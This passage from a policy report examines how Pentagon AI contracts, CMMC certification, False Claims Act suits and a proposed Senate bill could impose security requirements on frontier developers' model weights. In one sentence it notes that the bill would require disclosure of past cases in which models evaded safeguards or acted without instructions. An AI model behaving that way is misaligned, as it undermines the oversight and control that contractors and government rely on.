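They also doubt that the Pentagon will put security ahead of speed when the two conflict. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June a presidential memorandum gave him 120 days to review purchasing so that the Pentagon could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Officials with those orders have little reason to delay a contract until a security framework is finished.

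The next year's defence bill also tries to speed up the use of AI. A House subcommittee's draft from May 2026 would have created a framework for deploying models rapidly and a programme for reporting AI incidents inside the Pentagon. The summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* mentions no change to the 2026 act's section 1513, although later negotiations could have introduced one. (The draft has a section 1513 of its own, about autonomous weapons.)

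The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would set up a trial of automated tools for managing data security in AI systems. Such tools could help with the continuous monitoring that the 2026 act calls for, but the trial would impose no duty on developers. Committee leaders released the negotiated text on 8 December (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), and Congress still had to pass it.

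### How military contractors prove their security

The main scheme Congress wants the Pentagon to extend is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It has three levels, and a contract can require a company to reach a given level before it gets the work. Level 1 covers basic precautions. Level 2 follows NIST SP 800-171, a standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). Level 3 adds protection against more capable attackers.

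CMMC would need a major change to protect AI models. The Pentagon designed it to protect government information on contractors' computers, and a commercial developer's weights generally aren't government information. A developer could reach level 2 by keeping its military documents on a separate, well-guarded network, even if hundreds of employees could copy the weights from another network.

The scheme's history also suggests that an AI version could take a long time. According to Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*, independent assessments were to become compulsory for many contractors on 10 November 2026, seven years after the Pentagon audits that exposed poor self-assessments. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended that requirement and began a 60-day review. If the AI framework also took seven years to require independent assessments, they would start around the end of 2032.

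The main reason for the suspension was the burden on small contractors, Singsit (2026) reports in *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*. This burden was already a concern in Congress in 2025, when a Senate committee proposed the AI framework and asked for a report on how small businesses were coping with CMMC, according to Friedman (2025) in *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement*.

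Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that another likely reason was that businesses struggled to meet the existing standards. This is more worrying, because contractors were already supposed to be meeting them. If many weren't, the Pentagon has suspended the checks that would have identified them.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and that over half favoured the pause. That majority is unsurprising, because the Pentagon had asked the contractors who would have to pay for the assessments. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the independent assessors asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors were following the rules. During the pause, the Pentagon is relying on self-assessments and selected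 government inspections. Katie Arrington, who previously held Davies's job, opposed loosening the standard (Arrington, 2026, *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*).

The task force running the review had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). So the AI framework is supposed to extend a scheme the Pentagon is still redesigning.

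The argument about small businesses is much weaker for frontier AI. In May the Pentagon announced AI agreements with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. Most of them can easily afford the preparation.

Davies also said that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment shows a contractor's defences at one moment while threats keep changing. This criticism applies to AI at least as much as to other industries. Continuous monitoring would help, but the Pentagon would still need somebody independent to check that the monitoring worked.

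### Fraud suits

A false self-assessment is riskier for a company under a military contract than under a voluntary code, because it can lead to a fraud suit. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that lies about compliance to get paid can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. An employee who knows about the lie can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

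The international law firm Freshfields describes a steady run of settlements throughout 2025 with companies that had accepted security terms without doing the work to meet them. It expects something similar with military AI.

Suppose a developer tells the Pentagon that only 20 people can copy its weights, but an engineer knows that 200 can. If the developer made the same promise in its California framework, the state could fine the company up to $1 million for breaking it. If the promise was also a condition of a military contract, and a court found that the lie cost the government $20 million, the developer would owe $60 million plus penalties. The engineer would also have a strong financial reason to report the lie.

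But the False Claims Act punishes dishonesty, not poor security. A developer that admitted that 200 people could copy its weights might lose the contract, but it would not have committed fraud. It is also hard to prove that a company lied about meeting a vague requirement.

### A bill on thefts and other incidents

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, were proposing a more limited use of the Pentagon's buying power. Their bill would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million to disclose their security measures, who has access to their models' weights, and past cases in which their models evaded safeguards or acted without instructions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

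A company would have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it, and a serious weakness in a model within seven days. The government could therefore learn of a theft at one of these suppliers much earlier than under the three state laws.

Companies would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. This would give the Pentagon more current information than an occasional assessment, and a false certificate might support a fraud suit. But the bill's security guidance would be voluntary. If a supplier's protection was weak, the Pentagon would learn of it but would have no new minimum standard to enforce, though it could consider the information when it next chose a supplier.

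### How much power a buyer has

Setting security rules through military purchasing avoids some of the problems that slow other regulation. The Pentagon already has lawyers, inspectors and contracts, so it doesn't need a new agency, and Congress has already passed the law. If a standard proves too weak, the Pentagon can ask for a stronger one in the next contract. Other customers may benefit too, because a developer that moves its weights to safer machines for the Pentagon will often use the same machines to serve everyone else.

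The rules apply only to companies that want to sell to the Pentagon, so they don't cover Chinese developers or American developers that stay out of the military market.

The contracts may also be too small to change how a large developer protects its models. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $200 million is 0.4 percent of that revenue. If the strictest security tier cost more than the profit on the contract, the developer could turn the contract down. It might still accept for the prestige or in the hope of larger contracts later.

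In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the company's limits on using its models for certain kinds of surveillance and warfare. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of the May agreements, under which the eight other companies agreed to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The dispute was about how the military could use the models, not how well Anthropic protected them. But it shows that either side may let a deal fail, and that the Pentagon will go without a leading developer's models when it cares enough about the terms.

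The Pentagon could exclude one developer because it had eight other suppliers. If all of them refused the same security rule as too expensive, it would have much less power and would have to lower the standard or pay them to meet it.
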